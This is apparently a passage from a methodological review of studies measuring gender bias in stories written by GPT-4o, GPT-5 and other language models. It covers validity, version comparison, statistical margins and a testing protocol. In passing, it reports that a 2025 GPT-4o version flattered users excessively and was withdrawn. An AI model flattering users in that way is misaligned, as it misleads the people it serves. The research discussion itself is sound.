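Two tests that measure the same thing should give similar results, which Jacobs and Wallach call convergent validity. It can fail badly, as three studies of GPT-4o show. In Chen and colleagues' stories about workers, the model's share of men was on average 19 points below the labour figures. In the animal stories, 93% of its gendered animals were male. In Masoudian and colleagues' children's stories with no requested trait, about 72% of its gendered words were masculine. GPT-4o favours women in the worker stories and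 men in the other two kinds, so the three studies didn't all measure a single quantity that could be called "GPT-4o's gender bias".

Lum and colleagues tested this more systematically with seven models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families. They compared the kind of short tests developers often use with three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary software users, and reading exercises for English learners.

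One short test used questions about whom "he" or "she" referred to in a sentence about two workers, such as a physician and a secretary. The other measured whether a male or female word was more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". For the longer texts, the researchers had each model write 30 or 64 responses to each prompt for 40 occupations and labelled each one by its most common gendered pronouns.

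Among the three Llama 2 models, the one with 13 billion parameters was the least biased on all the short tests. The three realistic tasks had three measures each, and the same model was the least biased on only two of those nine measures. Picking a model at random for each measure would identify the least biased one about three times in nine. Results on the realistic tasks also agreed little with one another, so a model that did well on bedtime stories did not necessarily do well on user profiles.

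The study covered only seven models from two families, so it can't show that short tests never predict bias in stories, and newer models would need their own comparison. Some of the disagreement could also come from measurement error. With 30 texts per job, for example, chance alone could change a model's skew by about 0.06 in either direction, enough to reverse the order of two similar models. But the study is good evidence against assuming that a short test predicts what a model will write in a story.

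The sentences in such tests can also cause problems. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a 2021 paper by Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, lists pitfalls in fairness datasets. Subramonian and colleagues cite it for the point that the test sentences may be based on a poor definition of what they are meant to measure. Suppose a dataset pairs "The girl was gentle" with "The girl was upstairs". The second sentence doesn't contradict any stereotype, so a model's preference for the first is weak evidence that it stereotypes girls. The model may prefer the first sentence only because it is more typical of written English.

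Subramonian and colleagues examined whether the format of a misgendering test affects its results. They converted each of three sets of tests into two versions. In one, they calculated which pronoun made a given sentence most probable. In the other, the model wrote its own continuation. They tested six models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families. The two versions gave conflicting results for 20.2% of the items, and for 24.2% of those with the pronoun "xe".

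Agreement on about 80% of items could be no better than chance. If a model uses the right pronoun 90% of the time in both versions and the results are unrelated, the two sets of results will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the items. The researchers therefore calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated results and 1 for perfect agreement. It was close to 0 for every model and pronoun in one set of tests, and ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 in another.

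The set with better agreement has sentences built from the models' own continuations, while the other has ready-made sentences that the models would rarely write. This is a good reason to study stereotypes in stories by analysing stories, as most of the studies here do.

### Agreement with readers

Researchers can also check the measures against readers' judgments, especially when scores are hard to interpret. OpenAI's model judge agreed with people on most pairs of answers, but in the bedtime stories for daughters and sons, word counts matched reviewers' judgments much better for communion than for agency.

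Kumar and colleagues had readers compare pairs of texts, and the readers found the text with a personality profile more stereotyped in 66% of the English pairs. This is only weak evidence that the study's bias score is valid, because it doesn't show whether the score and the readers choose the same text in each pair. If the score also chose the text with a profile 66% of the time, but independently of the readers' choices, the two would agree on 55% of the pairs by chance.

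Validating a gender share requires readers to judge sets of stories, because they can't see the share in a single text or pair of texts. Researchers could show people 20 stories about engineers from each of two models and ask which set seems more stereotyped. If 16 of the engineers in one set are men and 10 in the other, most readers will probably notice. Repeating this with smaller gaps would show how large the difference has to be before readers see it. Researchers could also test whether readers judge a set with 16 women to be as stereotyped as one with 16 men.

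## Comparing successive model versions

If researchers find that a new version of a model writes more female protagonists than the old one, the cause may be a change in the model or a change in their method, such as a reworded prompt, a different temperature or a new program for labeling gender. They can attribute the difference to the model only if they kept everything else the same.

### What has to stay the same

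The prompts have to match word for word, since Gao and Kreiss found that merely mentioning gender can change which pronouns a model uses. The system prompt, a set of instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message, has to match too. In an app, the developer writes the system prompt and can change it at any time.

The same model name can refer to different versions over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document describing the model and its test results, reports that a new version of GPT-4o flattered users too much in spring 2025. OpenAI withdrew that version and changed the system prompt of the one that stayed in use. A researcher who collected stories from "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT before and after these changes could have tested two different models with two different system prompts.

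One product name can also cover several models. At its release in ChatGPT, GPT-5 consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. OpenAI kept training the router on data such as when users switched models. Smaller models took over once a user reached a usage limit. The same request for a story could therefore go to different models on different days.

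Researchers can show which version of a model they tested by using the developer's programming interface and recording the model's exact identifier. For example, Mickel and colleagues list "gpt-3.5-turbo-0125" and "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18", which end in the dates of the versions they tested.

Sampling settings also matter. In the animal study, the default temperature was 0.7 for Mistral Medium 3.1 and 1.0 for the other five models. If a developer lowered its default from 1.0 to 0.7, a male share of 75% could rise to about 83% even though the model had not changed. Both temperatures are worth testing, because the new default shows what most users now get and the old one shows whether the model itself has changed.

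Many recent models also have a setting for how much they reason before they answer. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest setting, which is closest to how most people use the models, and capability tests at the highest. A study that used the lowest setting for one version and the highest for the next couldn't separate the effect of the setting from that of the new version.

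A comparison between model versions has to use the same labelling tool for both. When few protagonists are women, switching to a tool that mislabels fewer men as women can make the new model appear to write fewer women. Researchers can prevent this by saving every story and relabelling the old ones with the new tool.

### Why old scores make a poor baseline

Testing only the new version and comparing it with a published figure for the old one can be misleading. OpenAI's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, are an example. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) lists a score of 62.6% for GPT-5.4. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) lists 55.7% for GPT-5.4 and 58.4% for GPT-5.5, before adjusting for the length of the answers.

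When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 together in April, GPT-5.5 scored almost 3 points better. Compared with GPT-5.4's March score, it would have appeared about 4 points worse. OpenAI had updated its implementation of the test between March and April, but GPT-5.4's average answer also shrank from 3,311 characters to 2,275, so a change in scoring can't fully explain the discrepancy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, datasets and grading methods change. OpenAI also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores less than three weeks after release, because it had misconfigured the test.

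Testing both versions together avoids these problems, but only while the old version is available. After a developer retires a model, researchers have only the stories they saved. They can relabel those stories, but they can't test the old model with a better prompt.

An open model can serve as a control because researchers can keep a copy of it indefinitely. For example, they can run the same copy of OLMo 3 each time they test a new commercial model. If the share of female protagonists in OLMo 3's stories changes by more than chance would explain, something in the procedure must have changed.

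### Training on the test

A developer can also improve a model's score by training on the test. Finkley and colleagues published their animal prompts, so a developer could train a model to vary the gender of bears and rabbits that go to the river, and the model might still make nearly every fox and badger male. This could happen by accident, since papers about a test can end up in a model's training data.

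OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with two of its tests of GPT-5.4, which measure whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails. The test cases came from the same data as the training examples, so the scores don't show how well the model would resist new kinds of attack. For some tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half of the hostile prompts from a program it had not used to create training data.

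Researchers who study stories could similarly write some new prompts for each round, with different animals and places, and give them to both versions. If the share of female animals rises by 30 percentage points on the published prompts but by only 5 on the new ones, most of the improvement is specific to the published prompts. The prompts have to be new each time, because running them on a commercial model also sends them to its developer.

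### How certain is a 25-point difference?

In the animal study, 40.2% of GPT-4o's stories had a male animal, compared with 65.2% of GPT-5.1's. Each model wrote 4,200 stories, using the same prompts and temperatures. If every story were independent of the others, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.402 × 0.598/4,200 + 0.652 × 0.348/4,200) ≈ 0.0105

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this, or about 2 points.

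But each model wrote 150 stories from each of 28 prompts, and stories from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how strongly. It is 0 if the prompt has no effect on the animal's gender and 1 if all the stories from a prompt get the same label. With m stories per prompt, the variance grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

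If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.5 = 75.5. This multiplies the margin of error by √75.5, or about 8.7, raising it to 18 points. The 4,200 stories then provide only as much evidence about prompts of this kind in general as about 56 independent stories would.

The 0.5 is an assumption, but GPT-5.1's results suggest it is not too high. Almost none of its birds and 14.7% of its cats were male, so the other five animals must have averaged about 88% to produce an overall share of 65.2%. The variance between the seven animals is about 0.13, and the total variance is 0.652 × 0.348, or about 0.23. Differences between animals therefore account for nearly 60% of the variance, before counting any effect of the setting.

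The models would almost certainly differ again on the same 28 prompts, where the margin is 2 points. They would probably also differ on other prompts of the same kind, but the margin there is 18 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 7 to 43 points.

Even a margin of 18 points may be too narrow, because the 28 prompts aren't independent. Four are about bears, four are about birds, and so on. If ρ is 0.5 for stories about the same animal, each model has only seven groups of 600 stories, and the margin grows to about 36 points. By that calculation, the study can't show that GPT-5.1 would also write more male foxes, horses and frogs than GPT-4o.

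These calculations treat the two models' prompts as separate samples, although both models received the same ones. It is more precise to compare the models prompt by prompt. For each prompt, subtract GPT-4o's male share from GPT-5.1's. If s is the standard deviation of the 28 differences, the standard error of their average is

s/√28

The subtraction removes anything that affects both models equally, such as a tendency to call birds "it". Pairing would reduce the 18-point margin to about 8 if the models' male shares had a correlation of 0.8 across the 28 prompts, but it wouldn't help if the shares were uncorrelated.

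Adding prompts would narrow the margin more than adding stories per prompt, as it does for a single model's gender share. If the same total of 4,200 stories came from 140 independent prompts, with 30 stories each, the unpaired margin would be about 8 points instead of 18.

OpenAI warns of the same issue in some of its capability tests of GPT-5. Its confidence intervals can be too narrow for small tests because they reflect how much results vary when a model attempts the same problems again, but not all of the variation between problems.

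Most of the 25-point difference comes from GPT-5.1 giving more animals a gender, since the male share of gendered animals was similar for the two models.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini

Mickel and colleagues provide some of the best evidence of change between versions, because they gave GPT-3.5 (January 2024) and GPT-4o mini (July 2024) the same prompts and used the same program to label gender. For each of 63 occupations, the models wrote 100 biographies and 100 personas without a stated gender.

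The share of women in the generated text rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini in most kinds of job. In occupations where most American workers are men, GPT-4o mini was much less likely than GPT-3.5 to generate only a small share of women, and it more often made women the majority. In occupations where most workers are women, the share rose further, and women made up at least 90% in more of these jobs. Mickel and colleagues found little change for technicians, plumbers, janitors and carpenters.

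If OpenAI had been aiming for an even split, the share of women should have fallen in jobs such as nursing. Mickel and colleagues therefore suspect that any deliberate correction was meant to increase the number of women rather than balance the genders. They can't confirm the cause, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained GPT-4o mini.

Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini generated some workers that the program could identify as non-binary. They appeared in 28 of the 63 occupations, but their share exceeded 1.6%, the figure Mickel and colleagues use for the US population, in only 12.

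The changes in individual occupations are less certain than the study suggests. Mickel and colleagues report a standard error below 0.003 (0.3 percentage points) for every occupation, but with 200 texts, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 3.5 points. The published figure may be the variance, which is the square of the standard error. In a single occupation, the two models would have to differ by about 10 points before chance was an unlikely explanation. The overall pattern is much more certain because it appears in many occupations.

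The program also left a larger share of GPT-3.5's texts unlabelled, so some of the apparent change could come from leaving those texts out of the figures.

Mickel and colleagues found that their bias score for word choice was higher for GPT-4o mini than for GPT-3.5. The score doubled for both female and male software engineers, cooks and chefs. They conclude that the newer model may have amplified biases.

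This conclusion is weaker than the finding about gender shares, because each model's score uses that model's own gender-stated texts as the reference. The score can therefore rise because the gender-stated and gender-unstated texts became more alike, even if neither became more stereotyped. Researchers could check this by scoring both models against one fixed list of words.

Mickel and colleagues also contrast their results with earlier research, including a 2021 study by Hannah Rose Kirk and others in which GPT-2 associated more occupations with men than with women. The long-term shift towards women may well be real, but the earlier studies used different methods. Mickel and colleagues point out that many of them stated a gender in the prompt or gave the model a choice of pronouns. Running the 2024 prompts on the older models would be a fairer test of the shift.

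### What OpenAI reports at release

In a footnote to the first version of their paper, Mickel and colleagues write that developers of commercial models probably already knew that their models wrote about women more often than about men. They base this on personal communication and add that nobody had formally published the finding. Developers can test a model before anyone else can, so their release documents could be the earliest source of such figures.

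The bias section of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card covers only BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. A typical question describes two people, such as a woman and a man, and asks which is bad at maths. If the description doesn't contain the answer, the model should answer that there isn't enough information. A model that always does this could still write stories in which every engineer is a man.

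OpenAI's 2026 system cards include a measure of generated text, adapted from its test of users' names. The user gives a name such as Ashley or Brian, the model greets them by name, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o is still the judge.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 performed about as well as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, or slightly better. It also reports that GPT-5.5 was on a par with GPT-5.1 and that its result was within the confidence intervals for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These results show no clear trend across the four versions, although small differences could exist within those intervals. OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6.

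Using GPT-4o as the judge each time makes the versions easier to compare. The choice of prompts is more of a problem, because OpenAI selected more than 600 requests for which GPT-4o mini's responses had shown a lot of bias. It estimates that these requests are about ten times harder than ordinary ones, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate of bias in normal use.

That factor may not be right for newer models. Suppose an old model and a new one both produce stereotypes in response to 1% of ordinary requests, but not the same requests. On prompts chosen because the old model did badly, the old model might produce them 10% of the time and the new one 4%. Dividing by ten gives 1% and 0.4%, so the new model seems less than half as biased, although the true rates are equal. This matters less for comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, because OpenAI didn't choose the prompts based on either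 model's responses.

The results can't be compared directly with the rate below 0.1% that OpenAI reported in 2024, which came from a random sample of real requests. Like the original, this test can't show whether a new version writes more or fewer female protagonists overall.

There is little evidence about models released since mid-2026. Wang and Song tested GPT-5.6 Luna in October, but they measured how often it guessed a person's gender from a name, not which genders it chose for its characters. No published study appears to have counted protagonists by gender in stories by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

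### A protocol for each new version

Researchers could repeat a study of protagonists each time a developer releases a new version, as follows:

1. Choose the main measure in advance, such as the male share of all protagonists, and decide how large a change would matter.
2. Keep a fixed set of at least 100 varied prompts, and write about 20 new ones for each round.
3. Use the programming interface, and record the date, exact model identifier, system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and any limit on length.
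4. Run the old and new versions in the same week, along with a saved copy of an open model.
5. Test each commercial model at a fixed temperature and, if it is different, at the current default.
6. Save every story, label them all with the same version of the same program, and check a sample from each model by hand.
7. Report the female, male, neutral and unmarked shares for every prompt. Calculate the difference between versions prompt by prompt, and base the margin of error on the number of independent groups of prompts, not the number of stories.
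8. Attribute a change to the new version only if it also appears with the new prompts and the open model's results have stayed about the same.
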